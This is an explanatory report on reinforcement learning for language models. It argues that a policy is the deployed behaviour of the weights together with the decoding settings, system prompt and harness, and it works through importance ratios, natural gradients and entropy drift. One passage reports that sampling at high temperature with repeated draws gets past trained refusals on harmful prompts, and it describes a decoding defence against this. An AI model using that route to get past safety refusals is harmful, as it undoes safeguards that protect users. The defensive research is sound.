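# A language model's policy and its weights: how decoding, system prompts, tools and inputs determine behaviour in reinforcement learning

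## From stored weights to actions: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm makes the well-rewarded actions more probable. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the method's first large-scale use on language models to 2022, with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models in mathematics, programming and tool use.

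Much of this literature treats the language model itself as the policy, though this usage is open to dispute. A network's stored weights produce no action until software runs the network, draws words from the resulting probabilities and carries out any actions those words specify. A developer can change the behaviour by changing the prompt or the rule for drawing words, without changing any weights. This is important in training because the basic mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the examples come from the policy being trained.

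### From weights to next-token probabilities

A language model is a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic operations. Many of these operations multiply by stored numbers that were set by earlier training. These numbers are called the weights, written θ. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The sequence of tokens it receives at one time is its context. From the context, the network computes one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

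Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a further function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

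The network outputs only a distribution over tokens, and other software picks a token. The distribution that the software actually draws from is called the sampler, written μ. It may equal the softmax output, or a developer's settings may change it, for instance by excluding improbable tokens. To produce a whole output y, the software appends each chosen token to the context and runs the network again. The probability of y is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

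### States, actions and returns

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the field's vocabulary with the example of a thermostat meant to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature. The action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One possible policy is to switch the heater on below 70°F and off above it. The transition to the next state depends on the physics of the room, which the thermostat cannot alter. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, often with later rewards discounted, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. A rollout is one recorded run from the first input to the end.

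Text generation fits this scheme in two ways, depending on what counts as one action.

| Term | One token as the action | One tool call or full reply as the action |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the tokens so far | The task, the conversation, the tool results and any working records, such as the remaining budget |
| Action | The next token | A tool with its arguments, or a complete reply |
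| Transition | Append the token | Run the tool and add its result, or deliver the reply |
| Reward | Usually zero until the last token | Often zero until the task ends |
| Policy | Probability of each next token | Probability of each call or reply |
| Rollout | The prompt and every token up to the end marker | The whole series of calls, results and replies |

At the token level, the environment only appends each new token to the state, so all the randomness comes from the policy, as Yang and colleagues observe. With tool calls, the next state also depends on outside systems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a research agent whose state holds the system prompt, the research question and the full history of searches and code results, over a typical run of 20 to 100 steps. Appending a search result is mechanical, but its content depends on the search engine. Databases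 and files also hold material the agent has not yet seen, and *ProgAgent* (2026) models such work as a partially observable process, in which the agent receives observations rather than the full state.

Whether an action is a single token or a whole utterance is partly a matter of convention. *ArCHer* (2024) constructs a token-level process to match an utterance-level one, so that any policy that writes token by token has the same value (expected return) in both. The choice still affects the training calculations. Some algorithms estimate how much better each token was than the average choice at that point. Others, Lambert explains, compute one such estimate for the full reply and copy it to every token.

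### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a coding agent which tests in a project fail. The agent's harness is the prompts, tools and control code that present a task to the model and execute its outputs. It first builds the context by joining the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, packs material like this into a single structured object and sends it for inference (InfoQ, 2026).

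An inference engine, the software that runs the weights to generate text, then computes the logits for the next token. The sampler draws one token, the engine adds it to the context and computes again, and this repeats until an end marker appears or the output reaches a length limit. The harness parses the finished text. If the text is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, here the test suite, and collects the result. The call and its result both go into the next context, and the cycle starts again. A Codex turn ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool call.

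Each pass lengthens the context. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call. The agent's software has to manage that window, and if it drops or shortens earlier material, the network computes its probabilities from less than the full state.

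### The deployed policy

The loop can be put into one formula. Write c(s) for the context that the harness builds from state s. The probability that the agent executes action a in that state is

Π(a | s) = Σ μ(y | c(s)), summed over all outputs y that the harness decodes to a.

The deployed policy Π is the policy that results from running given weights with a given engine, decoding settings, system prompt and harness. The formula extends equation 1 of *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* by Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), which sums over the model's raw token distribution. The version here replaces that distribution with the actual sampler μ, so it also includes the effects of the engine and decoding settings.

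The formula needs a sum because different outputs can be the same action. Here are two spellings of one tool call:

```
{"tool": "run_tests", "path": "src"}
run_tests("src")
```

A harness that accepts both formats runs the same tests on the same folder for each. Mu and colleagues count two strings as the same action only when the harness executes the same operation for both at that state. If μ equals the raw distribution and assigns probability 0.35 to the test request in the first format, 0.25 to the test request in the second, and 0.40 to a JSON request to list the files, the deployed policy runs the tests with probability 0.60.

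If the developer installs a stricter harness that accepts only JSON, the second spelling becomes an error, and the probability of running the tests falls to 0.35. If the developer keeps the lenient harness but always takes the most probable output, the agent lists the files every time, even though the network assigns running the tests 1.5 times the probability of listing the files. The weights and the context are the same in every case. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) writes the probability of a tool call as the probability of the tool's name times that of each argument. This product is the call's full probability when the call has only one accepted form.

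Mu and colleagues found in experiments that altering the harness can have large effects. They also account for errors by mapping every invalid string to an explicit failure or recovery action, because discarding such strings would change the policy being measured. If the harness responds to an error by calling the model again, they count that call as a new decision. The state must then include whatever the harness stores between calls, such as the number of retries left.

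### The policy gradient

Training adjusts the weights θ to raise the expected return, J(θ). The return may come from a test suite or a human judge, neither of which can be differentiated with respect to the weights, so policy-gradient methods differentiate the probabilities of the actions instead.

Lambert derives the formula in a few steps. The probability of a rollout τ is a product: the probability of the initial state, times the policy's probability of each action, times the environment's probability of each transition. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms depend on θ, so the derivatives of all the others are zero, and what remains is

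∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ], with τ drawn from π.

R(τ) is the return of the rollout τ, and the sum runs over its steps t. In training, we run the policy many times, and for each rollout we find the change of weights that would make its actions more probable. We multiply that change by the rollout's return, average the results over the rollouts, and move the weights a small step in the resulting direction. The learner is π, the distribution whose log-probabilities we differentiate.

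In practice, the learner usually scores the tokens of an output rather than the executed action. As long as the tokens come from π, averaging over the different spellings of a call still gives the gradient for the action as a whole, because each spelling leads to the same results and the same expected return.

### On-policy data, off-policy data and the importance ratio

The policy-gradient formula averages over rollouts from π, the policy that training is updating. Data from this policy is called on-policy, and data from any other policy is called off-policy. Off-policy data includes rollouts from a different model or an earlier version of the weights, as well as rollouts from the current weights under a different system prompt or sampler.

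Strictly on-policy training is rare. Lambert writes that it slows training substantially and that perfect synchronisation is technically impossible. Systems commonly generate text on one set of processors while another set updates the weights, so the rollouts tend to come from older weights. Han and Hu (2026) write in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that training can be off-policy even when the weights are identical, because the generating and training software can assign different probabilities to the same token.

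The standard correction is the importance ratio, the learner's probability of a sampled action divided by the sampler's:

ρ = π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

An action gets a weight below 1 if the sampler is more likely to pick it than the learner is, and above 1 if the sampler is less likely to. Suppose the sampler picks action A with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.2, while the learner gives each 0.5. A earns a reward of 1 and B a reward of 3, so the learner's expected reward is 2. Ten representative samples contain eight As and two Bs, and their plain average reward is 1.4. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B, so the weighted average is (8 × 0.625 × 1 + 2 × 2.5 × 3)/10 = 2, which matches the learner's expected reward.

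The gradient's error can be worse than the average's. Suppose a single weight θ controls the learner's choice, with π(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), so A and B are equally likely when θ = 0. At that point, the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

- On-policy, the gradient is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The weight should fall, which makes B more probable.
- With the sampler's data and no ratio, it is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 × (−0.5) = +0.1. The update favours the worse action.
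- With the ratio, it is 0.8 × 0.625 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 3 × (−0.5) = −0.5 again.

Many algorithms subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of the batch, from the reward before they multiply. With the unweighted samples above, a baseline of 1.4 gives −0.32, which has the right sign but is still the wrong size.

To compute ρ for a text, a training system needs the learner's and the sampler's probabilities for every token. A single pass of the learner's network gives its probabilities for all the tokens of a finished text. The inference engine must return the probabilities that the sampler used when it generated the text. No ratio can correct for an action that the sampler never draws, so Han and Hu assume that the sampler gives a nonzero probability to every response that the learner could produce.

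The ratio for a whole output is the product of its token ratios, so it can become extreme when the output is long. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.01, the product would be about 21,000. Real deviations partly cancel, but Han and Hu warn that over long agentic runs the products can span several orders of magnitude, so that a few rollouts dominate the batch. Many algorithms instead weight each token by its own ratio. This keeps the ratios manageable, but it corrects only for differences in how the learner and sampler choose actions at the states in the data. It doesn't correct the state distribution, meaning how often each state appears, which still comes from the sampler. The resulting gradient is therefore that of a substitute objective, which reliably approximates the true one only while the learner and sampler stay close.

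## Why the policy is better identified with behaviour

Training data can be off-policy even when it was generated with the same weights as the model being trained, and it can be on-policy even when the weights differ. This causes trouble for using the word "policy" to mean only the weights. A developer could use the word that way and still accept the formula for the deployed policy, by treating the engine, decoding settings, system prompt and harness as the circumstances in which the policy runs.

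### The argument from returns

The first of the argument's three premises is that a policy is defined by its action probabilities, however those are produced. In Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, a policy can be a lookup table or involve an extensive search. So a table and a network that give the same probabilities have the same policy.

The next premise concerns reward. The environment receives an action and responds with a reward and a new state, and the weights behind the action make no difference to the response. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, write the expected return as

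η(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ) ], with each action aₜ drawn from π(· | sₜ),

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. If two systems give the same action probabilities in every state, every rollout has the same probability under both. Their expected returns are then equal, whatever their internal construction.

The last premise is that the returns in the policy gradient are evidence about the distribution that produced the rollouts. If the agent ran with a system prompt, the returns measure how well it performs with that prompt.

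Reinforcement learning evaluates and improves behaviour, and the weights are the adjustable part of what produces it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* treats programs in general this way. It defines the value of a program l running on an architecture M in an environment E as V(l, M, E) = V(Agent(l, M), E), where Agent(l, M) is the rule for acting that the program implements on that machine. A language model's weights correspond to the program, and its engine and harness correspond to the architecture.

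### Weights and policies come apart in both directions

One set of weights can produce several policies, as with the coding agent whose chance of running the tests depended on its decoding settings and harness. Mu and colleagues reduced a trained web agent's success from 85.0% to 19.2% just by reversing the order of the fields in its input. The point also applies outside language models. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, has a "policy network" that suggests moves, but a tree search picks one, so the program's behaviour depends on both.

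The reverse case takes a little arithmetic. Consider a small network with one input x and two hidden units:

f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁x) + a₂ max(0, w₂x)

Let w₁ = 1, a₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and a₂ = 3. Swapping the two units together with their connections gives w₁ = −1, a₁ = 3, w₂ = 1 and a₂ = 2. The sum has the same two terms in the opposite order, so the output is the same for every x. But the list of weights (w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂) changes from (1, −1, 2, 3) to (−1, 1, 3, 2), a straight-line distance of about 3.2. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains that, in general, the network applies the same function to each unit separately, so reordering before that function has the same effect as reordering after it.

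Rescaling a unit's weights can also leave its contribution unchanged. For units like these, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the rule that the incoming weights can be multiplied by any positive number if the outgoing weights are divided by the same number. For example, a unit with w = 10 and a = 0.2 contributes exactly as much as one with w = 1 and a = 2.

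Language models have further symmetries, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys several of them. Adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax's output, so logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Adding the same vector to every row of the final weight matrix shifts the logits in this way. In the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others, the query and key weight matrices affect the scores only through their product. Any invertible change to one therefore leaves the scores intact if a matching change to the other cancels it.

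These equalities hold in exact arithmetic. A looser example comes from *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), which notes that networks trained on the same data from different starting weights end up far apart in parameter space but compute similar functions. The paper also cites a proof that, under certain conditions, reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries a ReLU network has, so complete knowledge of its function would determine its weights up to those two operations.

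Decoding can make agents behave alike even when their networks compute different functions. Suppose two actions are possible in a state, and one network gives the first action a probability of 0.6 while another gives it 0.9. If the software always takes the most probable action, both agents will take the first action in that state.

### Parameter distance and policy distance

The size of a change in the weights is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change in behaviour. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that a small step in the parameters can change the distribution a lot, and that it can take a large step to change the distribution slightly.

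The agent in the earlier example chooses between action A, with reward 1, and action B, with reward 3, where π(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) and θ = 0. The gradient of the expected reward is −0.5, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to −0.05 and lowers π(A) from 0.5 to 0.488. With the same rewards, the same starting policy can be written as π(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−10φ)), with φ = 0. The gradient with respect to φ is −5, so a step with the same learning rate moves φ to −0.5 and lowers π(A) to 0.007.

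The KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), is a common measure of the difference between two distributions p and q, and is zero when they agree. The divergence from the old policy to the new one is about 0.0003 for the step in θ and 1.8 for the step in φ.

Kakade proposed a remedy in 2001, the natural policy gradient. It measures progress in the space of distributions, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, by using the Fisher information matrix F to rescale the ordinary gradient:

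F(θ) = E[ ∇log π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s)ᵀ ], natural gradient = F(θ)⁻¹ ∇J(θ)

With a single weight, F is the average squared derivative of the log-probability. In the example it is 0.25 for θ and 25 for φ, so the natural gradients are −2 and −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ moves to −0.2 and φ to −0.02, and π(A) becomes 0.45 in both cases.

The agreement is exact here because 10φ is a linear rescaling. For smooth changes of parameters in general, *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) notes that exact agreement is guaranteed only for infinitesimally small steps. Large networks have too many weights for practical methods to invert F directly, so these methods approximate the result.

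Schulman and colleagues took up the same idea in trust region policy optimization (TRPO). They proved a lower bound on the return of a new policy π̃:

η(π̃) ≥ L(π̃) − C · max KL(π‖π̃), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

L estimates the new policy's return from the states that the old policy π visits. The maximum is over states, and ε is the largest amount by which any one action does better or worse than the old policy's average in the same state. The bound does not include the distance between the old and new weights. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600ε, so the penalty would allow only very small steps. The practical algorithm instead maximises L while keeping the average KL divergence below a chosen limit. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), bounding the policy update in this way also bounds the change in the state distribution. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler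 successor, discourages updates that move the ratio of new to old action probabilities away from 1.

This history shows that designers of training algorithms had good reason to measure change in behaviour. But Schulman and colleagues worked on simulated robots and Atari games and treated the network's probabilities as the policy, so their results don't establish whether a language model's harness is part of its policy.

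### How authors use the word

Reinforcement-learning software often uses "policy" to mean the weights, and practitioners' informal notes define it as the current weights or the latest version of the model. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.models.policy.lm_policy*, a module of a training library, defines a class called Policy that loads weights, trains on batches of data and saves checkpoints (stored copies of the weights). The same class also generates text, with an option for "greedy" generation. One Policy object can therefore run two policies in the behavioural sense, depending on whether that option is on.

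Some research on harnesses uses "policy" to mean what remains when the harness is removed. *Harness-S* (2026) tests each trained checkpoint under the original harness and under another selected for the task, to separate improvement in the policy from the harness's help at run time. In *Scale and Selection* (2026), a harness directs a robot's learned policy and records the results. Training then writes these recordings "back into the policy", which afterwards runs without the harness. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) turns a trained robot policy with frozen weights into a tool that an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can call. There, "policy" means one component of a larger agent, and the agent as a whole has a different policy in the behavioural sense.

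Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, comes closer to the deployed policy. This survey of training methods for teams of agents writes

π_θ(· | o) = LLM_θ(· | harness(o)),

where o is the raw observation, and adds that the harness also fixes the set of available actions. Zhang concludes that fine-tuning through a different harness gives "a different policy in the relevant operational sense". Two effects are involved: a new harness changes what the existing weights do, and training through it also leads to different weights. The usage is not quite uniform, since a diagram in the same survey labels the trainable model alone π_θ. Of the 84 works that Zhang collected, only one, Agent Lightning, makes the harness boundary an explicit part of the training set-up. Most of the methods train in a custom environment and then run in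 a different one.

At the other extreme, *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) uses "policy" for the harness's programmable rules, including its prompts, tools, memory and methods of building the context. It draws on the distinction in operating systems between policy, the rules for using resources, and mechanism, the protected machinery underneath. The symbols also change meaning, with π standing for the running harness program and θ for an update to it, while the model's weights stay fixed.

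Some writers on AI safety call the trained network the policy network and the mapping from observations to output probabilities the policy. In their usage, the policy exists only once someone has also chosen a sampling procedure. This is close to the terminology in this report, though an agent also needs a harness.

### The system prompt as part of the state

One objection to the behavioural definition is that it counts more policies than it needs to. The network reads the system prompt like any other input, so we can treat the prompt as part of the state. A single function π(a | s, prompt) then covers all prompts, and editing the prompt moves the agent to new states without changing its policy.

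Describing the policy as a single function that takes the prompt as an input is mathematically valid, but the trainer still has to know which prompt to evaluate it with. Suppose a prompt tells a coding agent to ask before it deletes files. The agent asks with probability 0.9 with the prompt and 0.2 without it. A trainer who records rollouts with the prompt and then scores them without it gets an importance ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, each time the agent asks, even though the weights are identical. This ratio is correct if the aim is to train the agent that runs without the prompt, because the data is then off-policy. To train the prompted agent, the trainer must score the rollouts with the prompt, which makes the ratio 1.

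In evaluation, too, rollouts under one prompt sample the model's behaviour only under that prompt, so their average return does not estimate the return under another.

Decoding settings are harder to treat as part of the state, because a network does not normally receive as input settings such as the sampler's temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. One could still add the temperature, engine and parser to the state, so that a single function covered every possible deployment. That function would depend on the code that applies the temperature and parses the text as well as on the weights, so the objection would no longer support identifying the policy with the weights.

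### Tools and the boundary of the environment

Others would place the harness outside the policy. A search engine or test suite determines what happens after the agent acts, which is the environment's role. On this view, the policy is the model's distribution over text, and changing the harness changes the environment.

The tools belong to the environment, but a harness does more than run them. In Mu and colleagues' analysis, the harness encodes the state into a context, decodes the model's output into an action and executes that action. Encoding and decoding help determine the action probabilities, while execution helps determine the transitions, rewards and costs. One of their harnesses lets a web agent make two clicks in a single decision, which changes both the available actions and their effects.

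The boundary between agent and environment depends on how we choose to describe the system. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives the example of a program that plays Atari games from shrunken screen images. The shrinking step can count as part of the agent or the environment, and the program plays the same in both cases.

The same is true of a harness, as a short calculation shows. Let d be the harness's decoder and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. With the harness outside the policy, the model chooses a text y, and the harness turns it into an action. The probability of reaching s′ through action a is

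Σ_y μ(y | c(s)) · 1[d(y) = a] · P(s′ | s, a) = Π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a),

where 1[d(y) = a] is 1 if y decodes to a and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is the probability with the harness inside the policy. Since the two agree at every step, they agree for whole rollouts.

Other quantities do depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. Jiang describes a problem with two equally common situations and only one possible action, which earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second. A learner that cannot tell the situations apart predicts 0.5 for both. If the step that hides the difference belongs to the environment, there is only one situation, and the prediction matches its average reward exactly. If that step belongs to the agent, there are two situations, and the prediction is wrong in both. The learner behaves the same way under either description, but a standard theorem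 guarantees a return of at least 0.5 under the first and only −0.5 under the second.

In reinforcement learning on language models, where the policy's boundary is drawn determines which probabilities the learner and the sampler have to match. Suppose the sampler requests a test run in JSON with probability 0.35 and as a function call with probability 0.25, and an update changes the learner's probabilities to 0.25 and 0.35. If the harness is part of the policy, the action is the test run, which has probability 0.60 for both sampler and learner, so the ratio of the learner's probability to the sampler's is 1. If the harness is outside the policy, the two strings are separate actions with ratios of 0.71 and 1.4. Both calculations are correct on average, but the string ratios add noise. Training systems generally still work with strings, because the inference engine returns probabilities for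 tokens and it is hard to list every text that a harness would accept.

The boundary matters more if the harness changes between collecting the data and training on it, for example if the weights stay the same but a new harness accepts only JSON.

- With the harness outside the policy, every string has a ratio of 1 and the old rollouts look on-policy. But they show function calls that ran the tests, and under the new harness those calls would produce errors. The environment has changed, and the importance ratio corrects only for changes in the policy.
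- With the harness inside, the difference is visible. The probability of running the tests is 0.35 under the new harness and 0.60 under the old one, a ratio of 0.58. The new agent also makes format errors with probability 0.25. The old rollouts contain none, so no reweighting can supply them.

One could even treat the random draw as part of the environment. The network's action would then be its whole probability distribution, and the environment would pick the token. Each rollout would have the same probability as before, but the policy would be deterministic, so the policy-gradient formula, which requires the log-probability of a random choice, would no longer apply.

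### Weights as the unit of training

The weights also seem like the natural thing to call the policy, because training updates only the weights and developers save, copy and release them as files.

But what developers adjust need not be what they evaluate. A thermostat's owner turns a dial, but the room's comfort depends on when the heater runs, and new wiring can change that without moving the dial. Developers also adjust more than weights. Krentsel and colleagues let agents rewrite their own harness code, which cut the cost of running the model by 61% on new tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of software application use, with the pass rate unchanged at 96.9%. For products such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, Zhang regards the harness, including the model inside it, as the unit of deployment.

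The weights can still serve as the policy's name when the engine, decoding settings, prompt and harness all stay fixed, because the weights then determine the policy. This shorthand misleads only when something besides the weights varies. Schulman and colleagues use it openly, writing η(θ) for the return of the policy π_θ and the KL divergence between two policies as a divergence between their parameter vectors.

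Training in one setting can also alter behaviour in settings that it never sampled, because an update based on rollouts under one prompt changes weights that the network uses under every prompt. *Harness-S* studies this transfer between harnesses. Researchers who study such transfer need a term for what the settings share, and "weights" or "checkpoint" is adequate.

Finally, an agent's current behaviour does not determine what it will learn next. The agents with parameters θ and φ began with the same policy and received the same rewards, but after one ordinary gradient step, one chose A almost half the time and the other almost never did.

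## Decoding: temperature, truncation and choosing among samples

Decoding settings are easier to write down exactly than anything else outside the weights that shapes a deployed policy. Each is a short rule that turns the network's distribution p into the sampler μ.

### The common decoding rules

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, argmaxᵢ p(i). Temperature divides every logit by a number T before the softmax:

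μ(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), which is proportional to p(i)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more probable tokens, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches 0. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

Truncation keeps a set S of allowed tokens, gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

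μ(i) = p(i)/p(S) for i in S, and 0 otherwise,

where p(S) is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the total reaches a threshold such as 0.9. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

Suppose the network gives four tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. At temperature 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2, so we square the probabilities to get 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, then divide each by their sum, 0.365. Top-p at 0.9, applied to the original probabilities, keeps the first three tokens because the first two total only 0.80, then divides each remaining probability by 0.95. The last column of the table gives the chance that the rarest token appears at least once in 100 steps, assuming the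 distribution is the same at every step.

| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 4 in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 99.4% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 | about 50% |
| Temperature 2 | 0.379 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.120 | over 99.9% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 | never |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | never |
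| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

Halving the temperature makes the fourth token about seven times rarer at each step, but over 100 steps the model still has an even chance of sampling it at least once. Truncation excludes it altogether. This difference matters a great deal if the token begins an agent's command to delete a file.

Developers often combine settings, and the effects interact. Temperature 0.5 followed by top-p 0.9 keeps only two tokens, because the first two total 0.93 after the temperature step. Renormalizing gives them probabilities of 0.735 and 0.265.

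Truncation came into use because long samples from language models tended to degenerate. The training loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a word that then appears, so a trained model gives every word in its vocabulary at least a little probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform one, and truncation as an attempt to remove the uniform part. To illustrate the harm, they mixed a uniform distribution into a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. It produced nonsense, because one stray word creates a history that was not in the training data, which makes the next predictions poor too.

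Truncation can also remove plausible words. GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps only "is" and excludes "was".

### Temperature and refusals

Temperature also affects behaviour that developers train for safety, such as refusal. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open-weight models on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. At temperature 2.0, the models still coherently refused an average of 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding, ranging from 84% to 98% across models and datasets.

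Drawing one sample per prompt understates the change, since a user can ask again. With ten samples per prompt, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent response that was not a refusal.

Whether a model refuses tends to depend on the first few words of its response, and refusals often start with the same words from one prompt to the next. If a refusal's first token has probability 0.95 and there is only one alternative, sampling at temperature 2 lowers that probability to 0.81. Sampling the alternative changes the probabilities of all the tokens that follow.

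Howard and colleagues propose a decoding rule as a remedy. The software first decodes greedily for a few tokens. If the text continues to match a known refusal opening, it returns the greedy response. Otherwise it discards the attempt and samples at high temperature as before. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3% and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time on prompts that the model answers. A temperature of 2.0 is well above normal practice, so most users would see smaller losses than these. But a developer who changes the temperature still needs to measure refusals again.

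### Training on truncated rollouts with an untruncated learner

Decoding settings can also make the training data off-policy. This happens, for example, if the engine draws rollouts with top-p 0.9 but the learner π scores them with the full softmax.

The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. The choice of baseline should not matter on average, and neither should adding a constant c to every advantage. We can check this by looking at the logits. When the sampler draws token a, the derivative of log π(a) with respect to the logit of token j is 1 − π(j) if j is the drawn token and −π(j) if it is not. The sampler draws j with probability μ(j), so the average derivative is μ(j) − π(j). With a learning rate η, the constant therefore moves the logits on average by

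Δz = ηc(μ − π).

When the data is on-policy, μ equals π and the movement is zero. With top-p 0.9 in the four-token example, μ − π is +0.026, +0.016, +0.008 and −0.050. A positive constant therefore pushes the fourth token down and the others up, and a negative constant does the opposite.

If we set ηc = 1 to make the effect visible, one such step lowers the fourth token's probability from 0.050 to 0.047, and with ηc = −1 the step raises it to 0.053. The sampler never draws this token, so no reward depends on it and neither change reflects evidence about it.

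The importance ratio does not correct this. Dividing π by μ gives 0.50/0.526 = 0.95 for the first token, and also 0.95 for the second and third. Multiplying every sample by 0.95 makes the movement 5% smaller but does not change its direction.

No other positive weighting would do better, because every sampled token other than the fourth pushes the fourth token's logit down by 0.05 times the sampled token's weight, and only a sample of the fourth token could push it back up. Temperature is easier to correct because a tempered sampler can still draw every token, so exact ratios remove the movement.

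Many systems also compute the ratio incorrectly. By default, the widely used inference engine vLLM returns log-probabilities from before truncation, so the ratio comes out as 1 and the data looks on-policy.

### The sign law

Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, worked out how this movement changes a policy's entropy. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. Entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and is zero for a policy that always picks the same token. Developers watch it during training because a policy with too little entropy stops trying new approaches and one with too much produces worse text.

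The theorem compares samplers by the ratio μ/π. A sampler is sharper than the policy if this ratio never falls from less to more probable tokens, and flatter if it never rises. Top-k, top-p, min-p and temperatures below 1 are all sharper, while temperatures above 1 are flatter. Under a sharper sampler, a positive constant in the advantages lowers entropy and a negative constant raises it. Under a flatter sampler, both effects reverse. The result holds on average and for small steps, for any non-uniform policy that gives every token some probability. In the four-token example, the step with ηc = 1 lowers entropy from 1.142 to 1.133, and the step with ηc = −1 raises it to 1.152.

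A high temperature followed by truncation is neither sharper nor flatter, and the theorem does not cover it.

Common algorithms sample a group of responses to each problem and subtract the group's mean reward, so the advantages sum to zero over the responses. But many of these algorithms weight each token equally, so long responses count for more and the average advantage over tokens can be a nonzero constant. Suppose a group has two correct responses of 500 tokens, with rewards of 1, and two wrong ones of 1,500 tokens, with rewards of 0. The advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The average over tokens is (1,000 × 0.5 − 3,000 × 0.5)/4,000 = −0.25, so training on this group with a truncated sampler will tend to raise entropy.

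Now suppose the two wrong responses were cut off at the length limit. Some pipelines exclude such responses from the update but still count them as zeros in the mean reward. The remaining tokens then all have an advantage of +0.5, and training on the same rollouts tends to lower entropy.

Wang and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion weights. They limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and about 30% reached that limit. The truncated sampler applied top-k with k = 20, then top-p with p = 0.95. The table gives the change in entropy per training step, in thousandths of a nat (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms).

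| Sampler and learner | Cut-off responses excluded | Cut-off responses counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated sampler, full learner | −9.4 | +11.9 |
| Plain sampling, full learner | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Truncated sampler, truncated learner | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Temperature 1.2, learner at temperature 1 | +21.5 | −11.6 |

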